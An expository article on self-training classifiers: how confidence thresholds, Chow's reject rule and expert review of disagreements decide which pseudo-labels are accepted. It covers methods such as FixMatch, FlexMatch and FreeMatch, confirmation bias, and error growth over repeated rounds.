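# Self-training with confidence thresholds and expert review of disagreements

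## How a classifier labels its own training data and when it asks for help

Self-training is a machine-learning method in which a model labels new data with its own predictions and then learns from those labels. It is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small amount of labelled data with a much larger amount of unlabelled data. It is useful because labelling data by hand takes a lot of work. An automatic camera in a forest can take thousands of photographs in a month, but ordinary training can use them only after someone who can tell a marten from a polecat has labelled each one.

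The model is usually a classifier, a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and assigns it one label from a fixed list of categories. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Unlabelled data are inputs without labels. A pseudo-label is a label that the classifier assigns and that is then added to the training set. Pseudo-labels can be wrong, and the basic training procedure treats wrong ones the same as right ones, so most systems accept only some of the classifier's labels. They set the other inputs aside or escalate them, which means passing them to a second model or a human expert.

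### The self-training loop

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. People label a small set of examples, and the classifier trains on them.
2. The classifier predicts a label for every input in the unlabelled pool.
3. An acceptance rule selects some of these predictions, which become pseudo-labels. Their inputs leave the pool.
4. The classifier trains again, on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together.
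5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the pool is empty or no prediction passes the rule.

The survey *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) explains why step 3 has to be selective. If the system accepted every prediction in the first round, the retrained classifier would learn to reproduce the original and so perform just like it. The survey's version of step 4 also weights the pseudo-labels, so that an engineer can make them count for less than human labels.

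Scudder (1965) analysed an early example of self-training in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*. A machine had to detect a fixed but unknown pattern that occurred at random times. With a teacher, it converged to the best possible detector for that pattern. When Scudder replaced the teacher with the machine's own output, it no longer converged to the best detector, but Scudder calculated that it would perform almost as well in any practical case.

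Thirty years later Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the full loop to language. One of his examples was the word "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. He had 7,538 occurrences, none labelled by hand, and chose two seed words to label the first few. Occurrences near "life" counted as living plants, and those near "manufacturing" counted as factories. This gave him 82 examples of one sense and 106 of the other, leaving 98% of the occurrences unlabelled. From these examples the classifier learned further clues, such as "animal" for the living sense and "equipment" or "employee" for the factory. It then labelled the whole collection, added the cases whose probability passed a threshold to its training set, and trained again, until the set of leftover cases stopped changing. Tested accuracy was above 96%.

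Yarowsky's version had a safeguard that the basic loop lacks, based on the observation that a word nearly always keeps one meaning within a document. In his 37,232 hand-tagged examples, words that occurred more than once in a document took the document's majority sense 99.8% of the time. So if the classifier had labelled three uses of "plant" in an article as living things and a fourth as a factory, the program could overturn the fourth label. In the five steps above, inputs never return to the pool, so a wrong label stays in the training set permanently.

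### Confidence, margin and the acceptance threshold

Most classifiers output a probability for each possible label, and the probabilities add up to one. Take a classifier with three labels, fox, dog and cat, in that order, and suppose it gives these outputs:

- photograph A: (0.97, 0.02, 0.01)
- photograph B: (0.55, 0.43, 0.02)
- photograph C: (0.55, 0.23, 0.22)

The classifier labels all three photographs "fox". Its confidence is the probability of the label it picks, which is 0.97 for A and 0.55 for both B and C. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, which is 0.95 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.32 for C. B has a smaller margin than C because it has one likely alternative to "fox", whereas the two alternatives in C are much less likely.

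An acceptance threshold is the confidence or margin that an output must reach for its pseudo-label to enter the training set. An output that falls short is vague; researchers also call such outputs low-confidence, uncertain or rejected. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would let all three photographs through, while a margin threshold of 0.2 would let through A and C and stop B. (With only two possible labels the choice makes no difference, since the margin is then always twice the confidence minus one.)

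Some methods use two confidence thresholds instead of one. *DiCaP* (2025) classifies images that can have several labels at once, so it scores each label separately. Two thresholds per label sort the scores into confident yes, confident no and uncertain, and supervised training leaves out the uncertain ones.

Coverage is the share of inputs whose labels the system accepts without escalation, and the accepted error rate is the share of accepted pseudo-labels that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, so reducing the error rate usually means escalating more inputs. *MTSSL* (2026) shows that, in a simple logistic model, a higher threshold reduces the number of wrong pseudo-labels but also the number of right ones. Amini and colleagues warn that very high thresholds rely heavily on the confidence score, which can be biased when the classifier has learned from only a few human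 labels.

How far a confidence score can be trusted depends on the classifier's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right. An accurate classifier can still be badly calibrated, such as one that is right nine times in ten but always reports 99% confidence. To measure calibration, people label a random set of inputs, called a checked sample, and compare the classifier's confidence with how often it was right.

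### Chow's rule: when a review is worth its cost

In self-training, the confidence threshold is often set by trial and error. According to *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026), the practice works empirically, but its theoretical justification is heuristic. If the alternative to accepting a label is to ask a person, however, the best threshold can be calculated exactly. C. K. Chow derived it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on documents such as cheques, and gave a fuller account in 1970. Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's machine could leave a character unidentified, and those characters went to "rescan or manual inspection".

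The derivation takes a few lines. Let *p* be the classifier's confidence in its label, *R* the cost of a review and *W* the cost of a wrong label. Accepting the label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Sending it to a reviewer costs *R*, whatever the answer turns out to be. Accepting is therefore at least as cheap whenever

(1 − *p*) × *W* ≤ *R*, or equivalently 1 − *p* ≤ *R* / *W*.

The system should accept a label if the chance that it is wrong is at most the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong label. If a review costs 1 and a wrong label costs 20, the ratio is 5%, so the system should accept labels with at least 95% confidence.

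To see the rule at work, suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 photographs, and their confidences fall into three groups:

| Photographs | Confidence | Expected wrong labels | Cost if accepted | Cost if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.99 | 6 | 120 | 600 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 8 | 160 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 60 | 1,200 | 200 |

The rule accepts the 800 photographs in the top two rows and sends the remaining 200 to a person, for a total cost of 480. Accepting everything would cost 1,480, and reviewing everything would cost 1,000. Coverage is 80%, and the expected error rate among accepted labels is 14 in 800, or 1.75%. This expected rate cannot exceed 5%, because no accepted label has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Chow's 1970 paper proves this bound in general. Some of the review is wasted, because 140 of the 200 labels sent to the reviewer were already right.

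Photographs B and C both have a 45% chance of error, so the rule treats them alike, regardless of their margins. Chow's 1957 paper also mentions a simpler scheme, which rejects a character when the second-highest output exceeds a set fraction of the highest. With the fraction set at one half, only B would go to a person.

Chow's rule rests on two assumptions, and the first is that confidence is calibrated. The error counts in the table come from the confidence scores alone, and nobody has checked the photographs. Suppose only 85% of the 200 labels at 0.96 are right. Then 30 of them are wrong instead of 8, and accepting them costs 600, while reviewing them would have cost 200. The error rate among all accepted labels is 36 in 800, or 4.5%. A check that this rate is below 5% would still pass, even though the system should have sent a quarter of those labels for review.

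*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the class probabilities, which are usually unknown in real problems. Fukunaga and Kessell tested the consequences in 1972, in a paper that also appears in Agrawala's collection. They simulated classifiers that estimated the class probabilities from limited samples, and predicted the error rate from the rejections alone, as Chow's theory allows. The predicted error rate was far below the actual rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

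The rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a cost ratio of 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8, so it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A system with one fixed threshold therefore mainly needs good calibration near that threshold.

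The second assumption is that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets 3% of cases wrong, the expected loss from a review is 1 plus 3% of 20, or 1.6. The threshold then drops from 95% to 92%, so it makes sense to accept more machine labels when the reviewer is less reliable.

The harm from an error is harder to estimate in advance in self-training than it was for Chow's character readers. A misread cheque has a roughly known cost, whereas a wrong pseudo-label does its harm later, through the classifiers that train on it.

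### Two triggers: one model's doubt and disagreement between models

A threshold escalates an input when a single model's confidence or margin is too low. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two situations in which a model is likely to make mistakes. One is ambiguity, where the categories overlap, as when a blurred photograph could show a fox or a dog, or where the model is too simple to capture the difference. More training data may not help with ambiguity. The other is novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data.

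Low confidence is a natural sign of ambiguity but a much less dependable sign of novelty. If a badger walks past the camera, a classifier trained only on foxes, dogs and cats must still divide its probability among those three labels, and it may well give 0.97 to one of them. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) also separates the two cases, and describes novel inputs as those that fall in regions with little or no training data. A system can test for novelty directly by comparing an input with the training examples before passing it to the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that if the system relies on the classifier's confidence instead, the quality of its rejections depends heavily on the quality of that measure.

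Confident errors can still get through. Suppose photograph A, which scored 0.97 for "fox", shows a dog. Its score clears a threshold of 0.95, so no reviewer sees it, and the wrong label enters the training set. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes three such errors in every hundred outputs at that confidence, and an overconfident one makes more. After retraining, the classifier may give "fox" an even higher score on similar photographs. Researchers use the term confirmation bias for a model becoming more confident in its own mistakes after training on them.

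Overconfidence seems to be worst when human-labelled data is scarce, which is also when self-training is most attractive. *When Confidence Fails* (2025) studied segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. As the amount of human-labelled data shrank, methods with a confidence threshold accepted pseudo-labels more readily, and the number of wrong ones rose sharply.

The system can also ask for help when two models disagree, which can catch some confident errors. A second classifier labels the same photographs, and the system sends a photograph to an expert whenever the two labels differ. If the second classifier gives photograph A 0.90 for "dog", both classifiers are confident, but at least one must be wrong, and the expert can decide the label. However, the two classifiers may make the same mistake, in which case they agree and the wrong label is accepted. If this happens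 more often than chance would produce, their errors are correlated, which is likely when both have learned from the same examples.

### Why the classifier takes the easy inputs and the expert gets the hard ones

Self-training and expert review both start by ranking the unlabelled inputs by the classifier's confidence. Self-training accepts the classifier's labels for the inputs with the highest confidence. Active learning, the general name for methods that choose which inputs a person should label, commonly sends those with the lowest confidence to an expert. It may also choose inputs on which several models disagree.

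If the classifier labels photograph B itself, the label has a 45% chance of being wrong, so it is poor training material. An expert's label for B is very likely right, and it resolves a case the classifier was unsure about. The classifier's own label for photograph A is probably right, and an expert would mostly confirm it.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the entropy of an output measures, in bits, how much uncertainty the true answer would remove on average. The entropy is about 0.2 bits for photograph A, 1.1 for B and 1.4 for C, so an expert's answer on B would remove roughly five times as much uncertainty on average as one on A. C is more uncertain than B by entropy but less uncertain by margin.

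Accepting only high-confidence labels may teach a classifier very little, because it already handles those inputs well. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) compared accepted pseudo-labels for photographs of the sky with the true labels, which the researchers had held back. At a threshold of 0.95, accepted labels were substantially more accurate than the predictions below the threshold, but training on them did not consistently improve the classifier. The study attributes this mainly to how little new information the confident examples contained, and less to the wrong labels among them.

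Inputs that are easy to label can still be useful for training when they contain more than the feature that made them easy. In Yarowsky's self-training loop, a sentence with "life" next to "plant" was trivial to label, but the classifier could learn its other words as clues for sentences without "life". By the end, "plant growth" had replaced the seed words as the top clue for the living sense.

A system can also keep the classifier's high-confidence labels and pay an expert to label the low-confidence examples. The expert then doesn't see confident mistakes, such as a dog labeled "fox" with a confidence of 0.97. Without a second classifier, people will find such mistakes only if they also check a random sample of the labels the system has accepted.

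## Image classifiers that keep only their confident labels

The simplest filter for pseudo-labels is a confidence threshold with no second classifier or expert. The best-known example is *FixMatch* (2020), an image-classification method from Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues at Google Research. They ran many of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They hid all but a few of the labels on its 50,000 training images and treated the images as unlabelled data.

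### One training step of FixMatch

FixMatch trains a neural network in about a million small steps. Each step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones, and handles every unlabelled image as follows:

1. The program makes a lightly altered copy, shifting the image by up to an eighth of its size and flipping it left to right half the time.
2. The network predicts class probabilities for this light copy. If the highest is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. If not, the image contributes nothing to this step.
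3. The program makes a heavily altered copy, for instance by rotating the image, changing its colours and blanking out a patch.
4. The network predicts probabilities for the heavy copy, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the probability of the pseudo-label.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For a single image the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the label it is supposed to learn. This is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. FixMatch's total loss is

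(1/64) × Σ −ln *p*(human label) + λ × (1/448) × Σ −ln *p*(pseudo-label on the heavy copy),

where the second sum covers only the accepted images and λ sets how much they count. Sohn and colleagues set λ to 1 for CIFAR-10. If the network gives the light copy of a photograph 0.97 for "fox" and the heavy copy only 0.60, the photograph adds −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, to the second sum. A photograph whose light copy scores 0.90 adds nothing. Because the program always divides by 448, the unlabelled images count for little early in training, when few of them pass the threshold.

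In FixMatch, a pseudo-label lasts for only one training step, unlike in the basic self-training loop. The network labels the image again the next time it comes up, so it can still correct an early mistake.

FixMatch needs the heavy copies as well as the threshold. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy copy with a second light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, barely better than guessing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, ran an older pseudo-labelling method with the same 0.95 threshold but no heavy copies. With 250 labels, that method had an error rate of 46%, against 5% for FixMatch. The heavy copies make confident images worth training on because the network labels an easy version of each image and then has to learn to give a harder version the same label.

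### The 2020 results and what has overtaken them

FixMatch misclassified 5.07% of the CIFAR-10 test images with 250 labelled images, and 11.39% on average with 40 (four per class). The same kind of network, trained only on the labelled images, had error rates of 42% and 65%, respectively.

The results with 40 labels depended heavily on chance. Five runs on the same images had error rates from 5.5% to 13.3%, though only their random seeds differed. With one label per class, the choice of images mattered even more. Ten typical examples gave a median accuracy of 78%, while ten unusual ones gave 10%, the same as guessing.

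Later methods have improved on these figures. Zhang and colleagues reached an error rate of 4.97% with 40 labels, against 7.47% in their own rerun of FixMatch. The bigger change is that researchers now often start with a network already trained on a large collection of images. *SST* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used such a network and reached error rates of 2.42% with 250 labels and 6.35% with 40. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, its largest network was 84.9% accurate using a tenth of the labels. FixMatch was 71.5% accurate, with a network about one twenty-fourth the size.

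*Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that pretrained networks can still benefit from unlabelled images, but need a method designed for them. It proposes combining the pseudo-labels of several pretrained models.

### What a higher threshold gains and loses

Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch with a range of thresholds on one set of 250 labels, then compared the pseudo-labels with the true labels. Some of their results, in percent:

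| Threshold | Test error | Accepted error rate | Coverage at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40 | 6.39 | 100.00 |
| 0.50 | 5.87 | 5.40 | 100.00 |
| 0.75 | 5.09 | 5.35 | 99.82 |
| 0.90 | 4.90 | 3.85 | 99.21 |
| 0.95 | 4.84 | 3.47 | 98.13 |
| 0.97 | 5.00 | 2.30 | 96.35 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 2.06 | 92.14 |

At a threshold of 0.95, about 1,700 of the labels accepted from 50,000 images would be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut that to about 950 but discard another 3,000 images, and test error did not improve. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The evidence for this is the poor results at 0.25 and 0.50. From 0.75 upwards, the test errors differ by at most 0.25 points, less than the typical variation between different sets of 250 labels, so the table does not show that 0.95 is better than 0.90 or 0.99.

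Coverage is 100% at thresholds of both 0.25 and 0.50, yet the test errors differ by half a point, probably because much of the filtering happens earlier in training, when the network is less confident.

The best threshold also depends on the task. For ImageNet, Sohn and colleagues lowered it to 0.7.

### Thresholds that vary by class and over time

A single threshold applies equally to easy and hard classes. If polecats are harder to recognise than foxes, few polecat images reach 0.95 confidence, so the network trains on few of them and stays bad at recognising polecats. Zhang and colleagues' method, FlexMatch, lowers the threshold for classes that the network has not yet learned well.

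Measuring the network's accuracy on each class would take extra human labels, so FlexMatch uses a count instead. For each class, it counts the unlabelled images that the network has put in that class with confidence above 0.95. It divides this by the count for the class with the most such images, which gives a ratio *r* between 0 and 1. The threshold for the class is then

0.95 × *r* / (2 − *r*).

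Suppose that, in a pool of 20,000 photographs, the network has confidently labelled 8,000 as foxes, 6,000 as dogs and 4,000 as cats. The formula gives:

- fox: *r* = 1, so the threshold is 0.95
- dog: *r* = 0.75, so the threshold is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57
- cat: *r* = 0.5, so the threshold is 0.95 × 0.333 = 0.32

With three classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.33, so FlexMatch would accept every photograph that the network labels "cat". Early in training, when most images have not yet reached 0.95, the formula instead divides by the number that haven't, so all the thresholds start near zero.

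With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, FlexMatch had an error rate of 39.9%, compared with 46.4% for FixMatch. But with 1,000 labels on photographs of house-number digits, its error rate was 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for FixMatch. A class can have few confident labels because it is hard or because it is rare, and FlexMatch treats both cases the same way. This may explain the poor result on digits, since some digits are more common on houses than others.

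*FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed threshold of 0.95 with one that starts at one divided by the number of classes (0.1 for CIFAR-10) and then follows a running average of the network's confidence on unlabelled images. Classes with a lower average probability get a lower threshold. Starting low lets the network use more of the data early in training, and raising the threshold later keeps out more wrong labels.

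FlexMatch and FreeMatch update their thresholds at every training step. Zhao and colleagues instead finish a full round of training, set the thresholds, select the pseudo-labels and train again. To set the threshold for each class, they average its probabilities above 0.5 and multiply the result by a constant, such as 0.8. If the "fox" probabilities above 0.5 average 0.85, the threshold for foxes is 0.68.

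They compared the methods on ImageNet with 100 labels per class, using the same type of network without pretraining. Accuracy was 56.3% for FixMatch, 58.2% for FlexMatch, 59.4% for FreeMatch and 64.4% for their own method, which updated its thresholds only three times. All of these adaptive methods set their thresholds from the network's own outputs, while other systems use human-checked samples.

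### How a network becomes more certain of its mistakes

The main reason to filter pseudo-labels is confirmation bias. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this bias by training a network on CIFAR-10 with no threshold. After each pass through the data, the network's latest output for each unlabelled image became that image's new pseudo-label. These labels were soft, meaning they kept the probabilities of all ten classes instead of only the top class.

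The researchers then measured how far the network's outputs were from an even spread over the ten classes, using only the images it got wrong. Its certainty about these wrong answers rose sharply during training. With 500 human labels, the final error rate was 52%. In a slightly different set-up, a network trained on the 500 labelled images alone had an error rate of 44%, so the pseudo-labels may have made the network less accurate.

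Two changes fixed most of the problem. One was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions. A picture made of 70% fox and 30% dog gets the label (0.7, 0.3), which makes the network less likely to give any class a probability near 1. The other was to put at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labels among tens of thousands of images, a random batch would contain only about one labelled image.

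| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Both changes also made the network less certain about its wrong answers, which supports confirmation bias as the explanation. They worked less well on a network with a different design, which still had an error rate of 29.5%. Arazo and colleagues had to add further random alterations during training to bring that down to 10.9%.

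### Why overconfidence weakens a fixed threshold

A threshold of 0.95 keeps the error rate among accepted labels below 5% if the network is calibrated, but neural networks tend to be overconfident. This is partly because the loss, −ln *p*, keeps falling until *p* reaches 1, so training keeps raising the probability of labels that the network already gets right. Arazo and colleagues, citing earlier research on mixup, attribute overconfidence to training on hard labels, which put all the probability on one class. FixMatch uses hard pseudo-labels, so once it accepts an image at 0.96, it trains the network towards 1 on that image, whether or not the label is right.

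Sohn and colleagues' results show that FixMatch was somewhat overconfident. With a threshold of 0.99, a calibrated network would get at most 1% of the accepted labels wrong, but FixMatch got 2.06% wrong. A fixed threshold also rejects fewer images as confidence rises during training. By the end, the threshold of 0.95 rejected fewer than 2% of images.

A threshold that rises with the network's confidence doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhao and colleagues tracked their method over six rounds on ImageNet, starting with labels for 1% of the images:

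| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Average threshold | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Coverage | 39.5% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy of accepted labels | 89.5% | 77.7% |

At the start, the accepted labels were more accurate than the threshold required. By the end, the network was right on 78% of them, whereas a calibrated network would have been right on roughly 86% or more. The share of all unlabelled images with a wrong accepted label rose from about 4% to about 20%. One likely cause is that the network was by then scoring images whose pseudo-labels it had already trained on. Its accuracy on test images still rose from 60% to 70%, so the extra correct labels helped more than the wrong ones hurt.

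Overconfidence is also a problem when the images change. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* notes that newer networks are better calibrated but still imperfect, and that calibration gets worse when new data differ from the training data. A threshold that works for cameras in one forest may therefore let through more wrong labels in another.

### Accepted images are not a random sample

A confidence threshold can distort training even when the accepted labels are correct, because the images that pass are not typical of the whole pool. Wang and colleagues derived a formula for this in a simple case with two equally common classes, one more varied than the other.

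Suppose a classifier tells cats from foxes by body length. Cats average 10 units with a standard deviation of 1, and foxes average 14 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier's probability of "fox" is 1 / (1 + e^(12 − length)), an S-shaped curve that rises with length and equals 0.5 at a length of 12.

At a threshold of 0.95, the classifier accepts animals longer than 14.9 as foxes and those shorter than 9.1 as cats. That includes 32% of the foxes but 17% of the cats, because cats vary less in length, so fewer of them are that far from the boundary. About 64% of the accepted labels are "fox", although foxes make up half the animals. At a threshold of 0.99, 95% are. More than 98% of the accepted labels are correct at both thresholds, so checking them for errors would not reveal this imbalance.

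A network trained on these labels may learn to treat foxes as much more common than cats. Its training set also contains only long foxes and short cats, so it learns nothing about the animals in between. Separate thresholds for each class can correct the class balance, but the accepted animals would still be the extreme ones.

### How much a threshold biases a statistical estimate

Researchers also use pseudo-labels to estimate relationships, such as how much an outcome differs between people with and without a trait. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* gives an exact formula for the bias that results when a regression uses a classifier's yes-or-no labels in place of the true trait.

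Suppose having a trait raises an outcome by 1. A calibrated classifier gives half the people a 0.7 probability of having the trait and the other half 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 turns these into "yes" and "no". Then 70% of the "yes" group and 30% of the "no" group have the trait. Because the groups differ by only 40 percentage points, comparing their average outcomes gives an estimated effect of 0.4 instead of 1.

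In general, the estimate equals the true effect multiplied by

κ = E[*h* × *s*] / E[*h*²],

where E means the average over everyone. Here *h* is the yes-or-no label, coded 1 or 0, minus the average label among people with the same control variables, such as age and sex. The other term, *s*, is the same difference for the probability. Neither needs the true labels, so a researcher can calculate the expected bias in advance, provided the probabilities are calibrated for people with every combination of the control variables.

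In simulations with a true effect of 1, the formula predicted an estimate of 0.248 at a threshold of 0.5, and the average estimate was 0.251. At 0.95 the prediction was 0.153 and the average was 0.188, a difference within sampling error. Using the probabilities without a threshold gave estimates within 2% of the true effect.

The loss can be much smaller with an accurate classifier. In census data on 30,162 people, about 92% of the relationship between high income and years of education remained after thresholding at 0.5. Even so, an ordinary regression on the 2,000 people with known labels gave a more accurate estimate than either the pseudo-labels or the probabilities did.

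The formula is less accurate when the threshold also removes uncertain cases, as it does in FixMatch. At a threshold of 0.75, it predicted an error of about 0.48, but the measured bias was about 0.03. At 0.95, it predicted 0.30, but the bias was 2.6. The paper attributes the mismatch at high thresholds to unstable estimates, since only 57 of 3,000 cases passed at 0.95. This explanation is weaker at 0.75, where 913 cases remained.

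### Recovering the discarded images

The images that a threshold discards are often near the boundary between classes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured this halfway through a FixMatch run on CIFAR-100. They divided each image's distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class, so a ratio of 1 puts an image roughly on the boundary. The median ratio was 0.43 for accepted images and 0.99 for rejected ones.

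The method keeps the accepted labels unchanged and adds a small correction network for the rejected images. The network gives each rejected image a new soft label and a score for how useful the image is likely to be. The highest-scoring images go back into training with their new labels.

To train the correction network, the program makes a trial copy of the main classifier and updates it once using the corrected labels. It then tests the copy on the human-labelled images and those with high-confidence pseudo-labels. The correction network learns to produce labels that improve the copy's test results, and to give usefulness scores that predict which corrections will help.

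Jiang and colleagues added their method to five existing ones, including FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, and tested each combined method in six settings. The error rate fell in all 30 cases, by 1.49 points on average and by 4.97 at most. Each figure comes from three runs, and many of the gains were smaller than the variation between those runs. One gain was only 0.02 points. The consistency of the gains across all 30 cases is therefore better evidence than any single result.

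The full method's improvement depended on correcting the pseudo-labels. When the researchers returned the selected images with their original pseudo-labels, the error rate was higher than when they left those images out. They also tested whether having more images could explain the improvement by lowering FlexMatch's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90. This raised accuracy on a fixed set of images near class boundaries only from 33.3% to 34.2%, while the full method reached 46.1%.

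Training took 7% to 88% longer, depending on how often the correction network was updated, and the finished classifier runs as fast as before. The corrections can also go wrong. For one image that could have been a tulip or a poppy, the correction network moved the true class from second place to fortieth, and the image still went back into training.

The method also leaves confident mistakes in the training set and counts them as right answers when testing the correction network.

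## What happens when a model is retrained on its own labels again and again

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet, the network became more accurate over six rounds even though a growing share of its accepted labels was wrong. Repeated self-training can also make a model worse, because each round's mistakes enter the next round's training data. The outcome depends largely on how many new mistakes each old one causes.

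### How errors carry over from round to round

Suppose that in every round a share *b* of the labels is wrong for new reasons, for instance because some inputs are hard. Suppose also that each wrong label from the last round leads to *k* wrong labels in this one, on average. Then

next round's error = *b* + *k* × this round's error.

This recurrence is only an illustration. In a real system *b* and *k* would change as training went on, and nobody has measured them for the systems below. With *b* at 2% and a first model that gets 10% of labels wrong, it gives:

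| *k* | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 14.1% | 16.5% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 20% | 30% | none |
| 1.1 | 13% | 28.3% | 57.8% | none |

When *k* is below 1, the error settles at *b* / (1 − *k*), the level that one more round leaves unchanged, whatever the first model's error was. Self-training therefore lowers the error of a model that starts above this level and raises the error of one that starts below it. When *k* is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect, so raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final error from 20% to 40%. When *k* is 1, the error grows by two points every round, and when *k* is above 1, it grows by a larger amount each round.

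*k* can be below 1 because a model doesn't necessarily reproduce every wrong label in its training set. If a few fox photographs scattered at random through the set are labelled "dog", the many correctly labelled foxes outweigh them. But if all the foxes photographed in snow are labelled "dog", the model learns the mistake and repeats it on new photographs of foxes in snow.

Human labels in the training set lower *k*, and so does an acceptance threshold, provided that the wrong labels have low confidence. Confirmation bias raises it, since mistakes made with growing confidence pass the threshold more easily. Long training on the same pseudo-labels also raises it, because the model has time to memorise the exceptions. So does keeping wrong labels permanently, as in the basic self-training loop. (Precision fell over time in NELL, a program that taught itself facts from web pages.)

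### Why a few rounds can help and many can hurt

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, worked out exactly what repeated self-training does to a very simple model. Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding up the results. They studied the case with more features than training examples, say 1,000 features and 500 examples. The procedure is:

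1. Fit a model to 500 examples whose labels contain random noise.
2. Draw 500 new inputs and label them with the model's predictions.
3. Fit a new model to these pseudo-labels alone, then go back to step 2.

The procedure has no acceptance threshold and uses no real labels after step 1. The analysis assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that each round draws new ones.

With 1,000 weights and 500 examples, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and the procedure picks the smallest. The examples give information about only 500 of the 1,000 directions in which the weights could point, so the fit sets the weights to zero in all the others. Each new model is therefore a copy of the previous one with some directions erased. (With more examples than features nothing would be erased, and every model would be identical to the first.)

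Noise from the original labels points in all directions, so each round removes about half of it. The signal, meaning the true weights, can shrink much more slowly. Suppose the signal lies along one combination of features that varies *s* times as much between inputs as any other. Almost any sample of inputs is then enough to identify that direction, and each round keeps a fraction *s* / (*s* + *τ*) of the signal, where *τ* is the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus 1. With *s* = 25 and *τ* = 1, each round removes only 1/26 of the signal.

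The expected squared error after *t* rounds is the sum of two parts. The part due to lost signal is

*B*(*t*) = *r*² *s* × [1 − (*s* / (*s* + *τ*))^(*t* + 1)]²,

where *r* is the size of the true weights. The part due to noise is

*V*(*t*) = *V*(*t* − 1) / (1 + *τ*) + *τ* *r*² *s*^(2*t* + 1) / (*s* + *τ*)^(2*t* + 2).

*V*(*t*) starts at *V*(0) = *σ*² / *τ* + *τ* *r*² *s* / (*s* + *τ*)², where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the original labels. The second term in *V*(*t*) is a small new error that each round adds because it uses only a random sample of inputs.

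With *r* and *σ* both equal to 1, the formulas give these values, after rounding:

| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The total error is U-shaped in the number of rounds. The first two rounds remove most of the noise, while the error from lost signal grows at first roughly with the square of the number of rounds. By the fifth round the model is worse than the one it started from. If the rounds went on forever, the error would reach 25, the same as predicting zero for every input. Wu and colleagues relate this to the collapse that other researchers have found in models trained on their own output, including language models.

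The U shape appears only because the signal's direction varies more than the others. If all directions vary equally, signal and noise shrink at the same rate, and the error either falls in every round or rises in every round. When there are several signals, the weaker ones shrink faster. Only a third of a signal with *s* = 5 would be left after five rounds, compared with 79% of one with *s* = 25.

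To test whether a real image classifier behaves the same way, the researchers gave random wrong labels to 40% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a neural network on them. In each of four further rounds, a new network learned from fresh photographs labelled by the previous one. Test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0%. When 80% of the original labels were corrupted, the error fell throughout, as the theory predicts when there is more noise to remove. The rise of 1.4 points is small, and networks rarely start with so many wrong labels. With cleaner labels, self-training would have less noise to remove.

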